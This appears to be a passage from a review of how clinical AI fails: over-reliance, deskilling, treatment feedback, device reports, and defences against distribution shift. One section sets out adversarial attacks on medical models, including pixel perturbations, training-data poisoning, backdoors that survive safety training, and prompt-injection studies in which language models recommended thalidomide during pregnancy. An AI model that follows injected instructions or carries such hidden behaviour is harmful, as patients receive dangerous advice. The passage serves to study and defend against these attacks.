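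Experiments rarely include the consequences of disagreeing with an AI tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an article in The BMJ, describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and the patient comes to harm if the tool was right.

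Toro-Tobon and his co-authors argue that relying on doctors as a failsafe shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The argument is persuasive where the doctor has no good way to check the output, but weaker where checking is quick, as with a summary that links each statement to its source.

Legal risk may push doctors in the same direction. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI system could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects this has a reason to follow advice that seems wrong, particularly if that only means an extra test. Missed diagnoses would not necessarily fall, because agreeing with the system is also legally safer when it wrongly reports a result as normal.

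Staff who must handle more than 20 sepsis alerts for each correct one may start to dismiss them all, including the correct ones.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians' ability to catch a model's errors depends partly on knowledge they acquired without it. In the Columbia research, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell. People early in their training are less well protected. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

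Experience only partly protects radiologists from AI errors. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, cited in the summary that describes the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, radiologists at every level of experience performed worse when the AI gave wrong scores for how suspicious an image looked.

If doctors lose skill by using AI, they may become worse at catching its mistakes and at working without it. The best-known evidence of such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that had introduced a system to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system, before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer,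 fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause is less certain because the study was observational. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from earlier patients, and the doctors may have been busier. The fall could also reflect reduced attention more than lost skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search the screen less actively, and might recover the habit within weeks. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then have all of them work without it.

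### Why doctors may not learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an invented disease and an invented drug to test whether doctors notice a model's mistakes once they see what happens to their patients. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An "AI" had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each patient the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

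The labels were uninformative, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But they significantly affected whom the doctors treated, and the doctors generally still trusted them after seeing all the outcomes. In the second experiment the drug did not work for anyone, and the doctors did not realise that either.

The doctors' treatment choices helped hide the error. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 24 of the 30 patients labeled "high" and 14 of the 30 labeled "low". On average, 18 patients recover in the first group and 13 in the second, so the label appears to be right. The doctor would have to compare only the treated patients in each group to see that the drug works equally well in both.

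Real doctors have more information about a patient than a label, and the participants, recruited online, had little at stake. But real outcomes are harder to learn from, because they come weeks later and the doctor may never hear of them.

### When treatment makes a good model look bad

A program that learns from hospital records faces the same difficulty, since the records show only what happened after staff acted. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of the 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 50 from deteriorating. Among the 900 unflagged patients, 50 deteriorate either way.

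| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Measured PPV | 50% | 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 50% | 29% |
| Measured AUROC | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Every measure of performance gets worse, although the model is the same and 30 fewer patients deteriorate, because those 30 patients now count as false alarms. A nurse who treats a flagged patient and sees nothing go wrong can't tell whether the treatment worked or the patient was never in danger, so staff may lose confidence in a useful alert.

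The effect depends on how many patients receive the treatment. Let *r*₀ be the risk without treatment for patients with a given set of inputs, *r*₁ their risk with it, and *q* the share whom staff treat. If the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike, the risk in the records is

measured risk = (1 − *q*)*r*₀ + *q**r*₁

In the example, *r*₀ is 50% and *r*₁ is 20%. The recorded risk is 50% if staff treat nobody, 35% if they treat half the patients and 20% if they treat everyone. This is a relation shift, because patients with the same inputs now have a different recorded risk, but here the model's own alerts caused it.

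A model retrained on these records would predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the ward alerts at 30%, the new version would no longer flag them. Staff would stop giving the extra treatment, and 50 of every 100 would deteriorate again. Those outcomes would enter the next set of training records and push the predicted risk back up. A hospital could repeat this cycle for years, with each version accurate only for the period its training data came from.

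Staff need to know *r*₀, the risk if they do nothing extra, but they can't get it from ordinary records once they respond to the alerts. Adding treatment to the model's inputs helps only partly, because doctors tend to treat the patients who worry them most, and the model may then learn to associate treatment with bad outcomes. Monitoring also has to account for treatment, since PPV can drop because the model has failed or because staff have prevented the outcomes it predicted.

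### When a bad prediction makes itself true

A pessimistic prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient may die for lack of treatment, and the prediction will look correct in the record.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the example of radiotherapy for advanced cancer in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so a model gives them a poor prognosis, and doctors spare them a treatment that seems pointless. But fast-growing tumours may respond better to radiotherapy, in which case these patients had the most to gain from it.

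| | Everyone has radiotherapy | Doctors withhold it from patients with fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within six months, fast-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Deaths within six months, slow-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUROC rises because outcomes now differ more between the two groups. In the earlier example, the AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.60 even though the model helped patients. A hospital that judged both models by their AUROC after deployment would keep the harmful one and drop the helpful one.

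Calibration would give some warning here. The model predicted a 60% risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 80% of them died. But if the hospital recalibrates the model, the predicted risk will rise to 80%, and the case for withholding radiotherapy will look stronger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcomes of patients with the same inputs, so it has been useless for choosing their treatment. One should therefore expect a model's calibration to change if it affects care, and someone has to find out whether patients did better or worse.

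These feedback effects arise only when a prediction changes who gets a treatment that works. They don't arise if staff ignore the output or use it only for something that doesn't affect the outcome, such as estimating how many beds the hospital will need. They are hardest to detect when the model predicts death and treatment is stopped, because almost no patient then survives to show that the prediction was wrong.

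### Recorded harm and its limits

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell.

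*Would you want AI making decisions for your doctor* (Blaze Media, 2026), an opinion column, cites a study by researchers from Yale and Johns Hopkins that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, according to the column. Publicly traded companies made most of the recalled devices, and the researchers suggest that investor pressure for fast launches may be one reason.

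The sixty recalled devices are a small share of the more than 1,300 that the FDA has now authorised, and they averaged three recalls each. A recall does not always involve the model. A company may recall a scanner over a faulty cable or a software crash, and may do so before anyone is hurt. Recall counts are therefore better evidence of hasty testing than of injury. They also miss models whose predictions gradually get worse, because no single fault prompts the company to act.

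The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system from Acclarent that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The same column describes a 2026 Reuters investigation of the system, which had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent added machine learning in 2021. By then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and eight of serious injuries. Patients reported leaks of the fluid around the brain, a puncture at the base of the skull, and strokes after a surgeon cut a major artery. One lawsuit alleges that the product was safer before the change.

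The rise is steep even allowing for the longer second period, and it justifies an investigation, but it does not show that the machine learning caused the injuries. Nobody can calculate an injury rate without the number of operations, and if surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, that would explain much of the rise. News of lawsuits also prompts more reports. Surgeons puncture skulls and cut arteries without such a system too, so an investigator would need to know what the screen showed when the injury happened and whether the surgeon relied on it.

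Other kinds of harm may never enter the database. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient dies, the record shows a death from sepsis, not a device failure. A doctor who accepts a classifier's wrong "normal" result may not remember it when the cancer appears two years later. Hospitals don't always keep the output or note which version of the software produced it. The totals don't give a reliable upper or lower limit on harm, because some harm goes unreported and reports that mention AI only because the device contained it can inflate the count.

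Safety organisations are starting to collect reports from people who use these systems. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to problems with AI. Reports from clinicians could include details that a manufacturer rarely knows, such as who saw the model's output and what they did next, but even a complete report can't show what would have happened without the model.

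## How adversarial attacks compare with other failures

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's inputs, instructions or training data to cause a wrong output. Attacks often exploit the same weaknesses that lead to accidental failures, and a report of a wrong diagnosis rarely shows whether someone caused the error on purpose. But because the attacker chooses the input, a model that does well on ordinary patients can fail almost every time someone attacks it.

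### Small changes chosen to do the most harm

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L the training penalty described earlier, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δ*ⱼ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *j*

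The limit ε keeps the change too small for people to notice. If ε is 2/255, no pixel changes by more than 2 of the 255 steps between black and white.

Such a small change can have a large effect because the attacker can make every pixel push the score in the same direction. Suppose a model scores a 224-by-224 image by adding up its 50,176 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by ε mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by √50,176 × ε, or 224ε. An attacker who knows the weights can shift it by 50,176ε, 224 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but the example helps explain why such a change has almost no chance of arising by accident, a point Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) make in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*.

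In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019, first released as a preprint in 2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues attacked three classifiers they had built to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Images | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
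| Altered by an attacker with access to the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered by an attacker with only a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

The similar model had the same design as the target. A real attacker might not know that design, but the team argues that an attacker could often guess it, because medical developers reuse a few published designs.

### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

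In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or misleading material in a model's training data before the model is in use. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when medical misinformation made up only 0.001% of the words and word fragments it trained on. The poisoned models scored about as well as others on standard benchmarks, so a hospital could not rely on those scores to detect the poisoning.

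An attacker can also change a finished model's weights and offer the altered copy for download. Goh and colleagues point out that this threatens hospitals that protect patients' privacy by running open models on their own computers. They cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which hidden behaviour survived the main methods developers use to make models safe.

Prompt injection uses hidden instructions to attack language models while they are in use. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it should work on as text, and can mistake one for the other. The hidden instructions can come from the user, or from a web page or imported clinical note that the model reads, and the clinician may never see them.

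Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated prompt-injection attacks on three small commercial models. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran each one three times per model with an attack and three times without, which gave 108 dialogues of each kind. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the dialogues with an attack (94.4%) and 4 of those without (3.7%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave unsafe advice in every dialogue with an attack, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36.

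The team then tried a refined attack on three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used only the most dangerous scenario, in which the unsafe advice was to take thalidomide during pregnancy. The attack worked in 14 of 15 dialogues.

Newer models have superseded all six, so a hospital can't use these figures to predict how a current product would behave. The figures also don't measure how often attacks happen, because the simulation assumed that the attack had already reached the model. No clinician reviewed the advice, and one might have stopped some of it, although hardly any physicians noticed the manipulation in the steered-advice experiment described earlier.

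### Who would gain from an attack

The argument that medicine is a likely target for adversarial attacks is mostly financial. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Doctors and hospitals benefit from higher insurance payments and insurers from lower ones, and the amount often depends on a recorded diagnosis. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm that a mole needed removal, a dishonest dermatologist could profit by altering the photograph. The team mentions a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

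A drug company could also gain by altering scans so that tumours seemed to shrink during a trial, and an insurer could gain by making mild disease look like no disease. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor with a kinder motive, who words a patient's record so that an insurer's model will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs.

Medical images also make good targets. Hospitals take them in standard positions and lighting, so an attacker doesn't have to allow for much variation. Experts disagree about many borderline cases, so a reviewer who saw a surprising result might not suspect tampering.

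Some people already tailor their submissions to influence automated decisions. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe upcoding, in which providers bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. They also cite advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. The advice was to bill instead for its component conditions, such as high blood pressure. Providers who do this state nothing false, but they leave out a true diagnosis to improve their chance of being paid.

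Evidence of more sophisticated attacks outside laboratories is much scarcer. In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found one in health care. Among more recent warnings, Lee and colleagues rely on a simulation, and Goh and colleagues support their account of poisoning and prompt injection with research demonstrations and hypothetical hospital cases. Real attacks may be more common than this evidence suggests, because an altered image looks normal and a hospital that finds a wrong output will probably attribute it to an ordinary error.

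Financial gain is also a better explanation for why someone would deceive a classifier than for why they would use an adversarial attack to do it. A dermatologist can simply send in a photograph of another patient's mole, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect fraudsters to try this first. Altering the pixels becomes worthwhile once insurers check that each photograph belongs to the right patient.

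### Attacks beside accidental failures

A distribution shift can make predictions somewhat worse for everyone at a hospital, while an attack can make them completely wrong for the patients the attacker selects. *Deploying deep learning models on unseen medical imaging using adversarial domain adaptation* used 868,549 chest X-rays from four academic medical centres. With no attacker involved, a classifier's average AUROC was 0.78 on internal test films and 0.71 on external ones. In the 2018 experiments, attackers with access to the model reduced the AUROC to 0, meaning that every sick patient scored lower than every healthy one.

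| Failure | Who selects the input | How often it occurs | What evidence reveals it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An attacker | Unknown in hospitals | A comparison with the original image | Protecting image files, training on altered images |
| Data poisoning | An attacker chooses some of the training data | Unknown in hospitals | Records of where data and models came from, tests for hidden behaviour | Using only traceable data and models |
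| Prompt injection | An attacker writes text that the model reads | Unknown in hospitals | Logs of everything the model read, simulated attacks | Limiting what the model can read and do |
| Distribution shift | Nobody: patients, equipment or practice differ | Common, since most radiology algorithms do worse on external data | Local validation, monitoring | Training data from several hospitals, recalibration |
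| Shortcut learning | Nobody: the cue arrives with the patient | Unknown, because most studies don't test for it | Swapping the cue, or comparing patients alike in it | Training data that break the link between cue and disease |
| Wrong label or label leakage | Developers choose the label and predictors | Unknown | A stricter label, scores from before treatment | A label closer to the patient's actual condition |
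| Failure in a patient group | Nobody: some patients differ from the majority | Varies with the model and group | Separate results for each group | More cases from that group |
| Reliance on wrong output | A clinician or patient consults the model | Varies widely between experiments | Trials with an unaided comparison group | Output that users can check quickly |

An ordinary test set can reveal some accidental failures because it contains ordinary patients. Even a large test set won't reveal a weakness to adversarial attacks unless the testers add attacks to it. A classifier that resists attacks in a laboratory may still fail at a new hospital.

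### The shared cause

Adversarial examples and shortcut learning both arise because training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, including features that people would not rely on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines two properties of such features. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the value of a feature of image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image. A useful feature that isn't robust helps the model classify ordinary images but lets an attacker reverse its answer.

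To test whether such fragile features carry real information, the team altered a collection of small everyday photographs. They chose a new class for each photograph at random, changed the pixels very slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and then gave it that class as its label. The new labels looked wrong to a person, since a photograph that still showed a dog might be labelled "cat".

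The team then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs and 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The visible objects in its training photographs were randomly related to the labels, so the new network could hardly have learned from them. It must have learned mainly from patterns too faint for people to see, which also occur in ordinary photographs.

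Ilyas and colleagues did not use medical images, and they don't claim that every adversarial example has this cause. But their explanation also fits medical classifiers, which learn from a similar penalty.

A fragile feature and a shortcut can still be quite different things. The table gives four hypothetical features of a chest X-ray.

| Feature | Withstands tiny pixel changes | Still predicts disease at a new hospital |
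|---|---|---|
| A large area of fluid around the lung | Yes | Yes |
| A chest drain | Yes | No |
| A faint texture caused by the disease | No | Yes |
| Faint noise from one hospital's scanner | No | No |

Training a model to resist tiny changes discourages it from using the faint texture and the scanner noise, but not the drain, which is just as visible after every pixel has changed by two steps. Adversarial weakness and spurious correlation may still overlap, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes fragile features that are only artefacts of a dataset, like the scanner noise here.

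### Why resisting small changes doesn't help at a new hospital

The usual defence, adversarial training, alters the training images to mislead the model and then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. This protects the model only against images within ε of the training images. A film from another hospital can differ from them by far more than ε in brightness, sharpness and the patient's position.

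Adversarial training can even increase reliance on a shortcut. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains why this happens in simple models that add up weighted features. Suppose a sign of disease and a spurious cue always occur together in the training data and are equally strong. A model would make the same predictions on unaltered patient data whether it gave a weight of 1 to the sign alone or 0.5 each to the sign and the cue.

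If the attacker's limit applies to the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), the attacker can shift the score by up to ε when the model uses only the sign, but by at most √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or about 0.71ε, when the model weights the sign and the cue equally. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the cue, even though half its score becomes unreliable wherever the cue and the disease are not linked.

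The result is different if the limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can then shift either model's score by ε, so using the cue brings no advantage unless the cue is stronger than the sign. A cue three times as strong would need a third of the weight, so the attacker could shift a score based on it alone by only 0.33ε. A bright chest drain beside the faint edge of a collapsed lung might be such a cue.

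Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained models on five collections of everyday images and found that these models relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did. But in experiments using only artificial data, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that per-feature changes can reduce reliance on a spurious cue when the cue is only moderately linked to the label or when the real evidence is easy to learn.

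Larger comparisons also give little reason to expect that resistance to attacks protects a model from distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Models that resisted artificial changes to images, including attacks, were often little or no better at handling natural differences between collections of photographs. Adversarially trained models held up better than expected across neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly, but were still less accurate there on average than ordinary models. Larger and more varied training data helped most with natural shifts. In radiology, Suleman and colleagues likewise report that models lost less performance at new hospitals in studies that trained on data from several centres.

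Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found that adversarially trained models were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on kinds of image they had never seen, in all four collections in the main comparison. On wildlife photographs, for example, accuracy on the unseen kind was 44% with ordinary training and 28% with adversarial training. Some resistance to attack carried over to the unseen kinds, including in a medical test with a real distribution shift. A hospital could therefore buy an adversarially trained model that still resists attacks on its films but diagnoses them no better than an ordinarily trained one.

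The most relevant medical evidence comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained classifiers on 191,027 chest X-rays and tested them on 22,433 from another source. Their best adversarially trained model, which used separate internal settings for real and altered images, roughly matched the ordinarily trained model overall but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

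Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, found that medical imaging models that performed similarly on new data could differ greatly in how well they resisted adversarial attacks. Good results in external validation are therefore poor evidence that a model will resist attacks.

### How much priority attacks deserve

Most hospitals should deal with distribution shift and spurious correlations before adversarial attacks, because these harm patients without anyone planning it. Suppose a hospital sees 3,000 patients with a pneumothorax in a year, and a new scanner lowers a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The classifier would then miss 150 more patients that year. An attacker would have to alter the X-rays of 150 patients whose pneumothorax the classifier would otherwise have detected to do the same damage.

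Defences can also make ordinary diagnoses worse. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports that adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, but lowered it on unaltered images. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how common attacks are. If the defence costs *c* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains *g* points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of attacked images is above

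*c* / (*c* + *g*)

In one of Alhamoud and colleagues' collections, the loss was 1.9 points and the gain 74.4, so attacks would have to make up at least 2.4% of images for the gain to offset the loss. On an unseen kind of image, the loss was 5.0 points and the gain 56.4, which raises the break-even share to 8%. Few hospitals could reasonably expect attacks on that scale. However, Han and colleagues found no significant loss on films from the original source when they used a large training set and their modified method.

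Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues see a risk in acting too early, since rules written before anyone knows what real attacks look like could guard against the wrong ones and slow down useful systems. They also warn against waiting too long, because hospital software is slow to change. In 2013, most US hospitals still used diagnosis codes published in 1978.

The case for acting now is much stronger for language models. If a hospital's model reads web pages or outside documents, an attacker may not need to break into the hospital's systems. One poisoned model could also affect patients at every hospital that uses it. The possible harm is greater if the model can act without a person, for example by changing a medication list, than if it only drafts discharge instructions. Lee and colleagues add that US and European regulators don't require developers to test for attacks, so a hospital can't assume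 that anyone has tested its model for them.

Several defences against adversarial attacks don't reduce diagnostic accuracy. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest that imaging machines store a digital fingerprint of each image, which would show whether anyone changed the file later. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal tampering before the machine took the picture. Goh and colleagues recommend giving a language model access only to the data and functions its task requires, and having a clinician approve important actions. Limiting access is more dependable than requiring approval, because it still works when a clinician misses a bad recommendation.

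How much a hospital should do to defend against adversarial attacks depends on who can alter a model's inputs and who gains from its output. An attacker has little opportunity or incentive to target a classifier that takes images directly from the hospital's own scanner and whose results don't affect payments. A language model that processes outside documents and can change prescriptions is at greater risk, so a hospital should test it with simulated attacks before connecting it to patients' records.

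## Training models to withstand shift and spurious cues

Adversarial training rarely helps a model at a new hospital. Developers can instead collect more varied data, give more weight to the patients a model serves worst, remove information about the hospital or another cue from the model's internal representations, or adjust the finished model with local data. Each method requires advance knowledge that developers often lack, such as which cue is misleading or what happened to patients at the new hospital.

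### More varied data

A cue helps a network in training only if it correlates with the diagnosis. If the training X-rays include many collapsed lungs without a chest drain, and many drains in patients whose lungs have not collapsed, the network gains little from recognising the drain. Developers need to know which correlations to remove from the training data, or to have data from enough sites that a correlation found in one is missing in others.

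Adding training data from a hospital with a very different disease prevalence can make a model less robust to shift, because the model can then use the hospital as a cue for the diagnosis, as in the Mount Sinai and NIH pneumonia experiment.

Large datasets alone don't remove hospital cues. Developers pretrain pathology foundation models on very large collections of microscope slides so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models by comparing each small patch of a slide with the 50 patches whose embeddings were most similar. Those neighbours shared the patch's cancer type more often than its medical centre in only one model. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that the hospital signal has become sharper over two generations of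 these models.

Both findings concern what the networks encode, which may not affect a diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested diagnosis directly by training slide classifiers on data with increasingly strong correlations between medical centre and label. The classifiers' robustness depended partly on how they combined a slide's patches into one prediction, so the choice of foundation model is only part of the problem.

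Developers can also add variety by editing the training images. For skin photographs, Butler and colleagues suggest painting out doctors' ink marks. This works only for a cue that someone has already identified, and the edit must not leave a new cue behind. Developers can cover random parts of each image without knowing the cue, but *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) warns that this can hide small signs of disease and leave the shortcut in place.

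### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the loss (the penalty described earlier) averaged over all patients. Worst-group training, often called group distributionally robust optimisation, calculates the average loss within each group and minimises the largest average. The two methods can select different models, as in this hypothetical case.

| | Loss in 90% of patients | Loss in the other 10% | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
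|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.187 | 0.25 |

Minimizing average loss selects A, while minimizing worst-group loss selects B. Reweighting is a milder method that gives the small group more weight than its share of the data. If the small group gets a weight *w* and the large group 1 − *w*, the weighted loss is 0.10 + 0.50*w* for A and 0.18 + 0.07*w* for B, so B has the lower loss once *w* exceeds about 19%. For the same reason, B would have the lower average loss at any hospital where the small group made up more than about 19% of patients.

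Choosing B makes predictions worse for nine patients in ten. If staff can tell which group a patient belongs to, they could use A for the large group and B for the small one, which gives an average loss of 0.115, lower than either model's alone. The choice between A and B is therefore hardest when nobody can identify the group at the bedside, though developers still need to identify it in the training data.

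Worst-group training can also go wrong when a group's loss is high for reasons that training can't fix, such as blurred films or frequent labelling errors. The loss will stay high whatever the model learns, and the method may reduce accuracy in other groups for almost no gain. If a group is very small, the network can memorise its patients because it trains on the same few again and again.

Many methods need accurate labels for the spurious cue on all the training data, which Boland and colleagues consider a critical limitation. Some methods guess the labels instead, for example from an ordinary model's errors. Boland and colleagues propose training a "teacher" network on a small, hand-picked set of images without the cue. A second network then learns from the full dataset while also matching the teacher's predictions at several stages of its calculation. In many of their tests, the second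 network did about as well as a network trained on data without the cue. However, the researchers had added the cues themselves, so they knew which images were clean. A hospital that doesn't know which spurious cues are in its data would find it harder to pick the teacher's images.

### Preparing for later years

Developers can apply the same worst-case reasoning to time by treating each past year as a group. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, the study that moved models from Boston to Duke, does this with a method called ADAPT. "Adversarial" here refers to the search for the worst case, not to an attacker. The study's models predict whether a patient with a mental health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year.

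1. The researchers fit a separate logistic regression to each past year and to the current one.
2. They form weighted mixtures of these models and keep the mixtures that still predict well in current patients set aside for this purpose.
3. They choose the model that has the smallest loss in the worst of the futures that the remaining mixtures represent.

The table gives the results in Boston. "Pooled" means one model trained on all years together, and "maximin" means a model trained for the worst case among all mixtures of past years, including mixtures that no longer fit current patients.

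| Method | AUROC, same year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

As at Duke, the method whose performance fell least over eight years was also the least accurate at the start. ADAPT's advantage over the pooled model is smaller than the percentages suggest, because they measure the loss as a share of the AUROC above 0.5. A model that starts at 0.815 and loses 7.7% falls to about 0.79, while a pooled model that starts at 0.80 would fall to about 0.76.

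The records are real and span a change of diagnosis codes and the start of the pandemic, but the evidence covers one kind of prediction in two health systems. The study measured only how well the models ranked patients by risk. It also sampled 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one, so the predicted risks would need the odds correction described earlier before a clinic could use them. ADAPT needs only the coefficients of the old models, not the old patients' records, which makes it practical for hospitals that can't share data. Its main assumption is that future data will resemble some mixture of past data, and the researchers acknowledge that data from a new pandemic might not.

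### Removing the cue from the embedding

Instead of changing the data, developers can try to remove the cue from the network's embedding. In the adversarial version, one classifier learns to predict the disease from the embedding and another learns to predict the hospital. Training changes the embedding to reduce

L(disease) − λL(hospital)

where L is each classifier's loss. The minus sign rewards an embedding that makes the hospital harder to recognise, and λ sets how much that counts. Another version splits the embedding into two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Both versions need the hospital or cue recorded for every training patient.

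In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared these methods with rebalancing, a form of reweighting that repeats the rarer combinations of cue and disease during training. One task was to detect pleural effusion on Stanford chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. Another was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the cue. The researchers selected training images so that cue and disease matched in 95% of them. They then tested the models on images with no such link and on images where it was reversed. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

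| Training method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Split embedding | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Split embedding and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining the two approaches works better than rebalancing alone. It did on the eye scans, though the cue there was artificial. On the X-rays, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the difference of 0.01 between the methods is much smaller than the variation between training runs. A simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the disease part of the embedding 67% of the time after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% for the combined method, but removing this extra information evidently brought little benefit.

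A 95% match is also an extreme test. In the benchmark's third task, which used handwritten digits, none of the methods helped much until the match exceeded 85%. A hospital whose data contain a weaker spurious correlation might therefore gain little from any of them.

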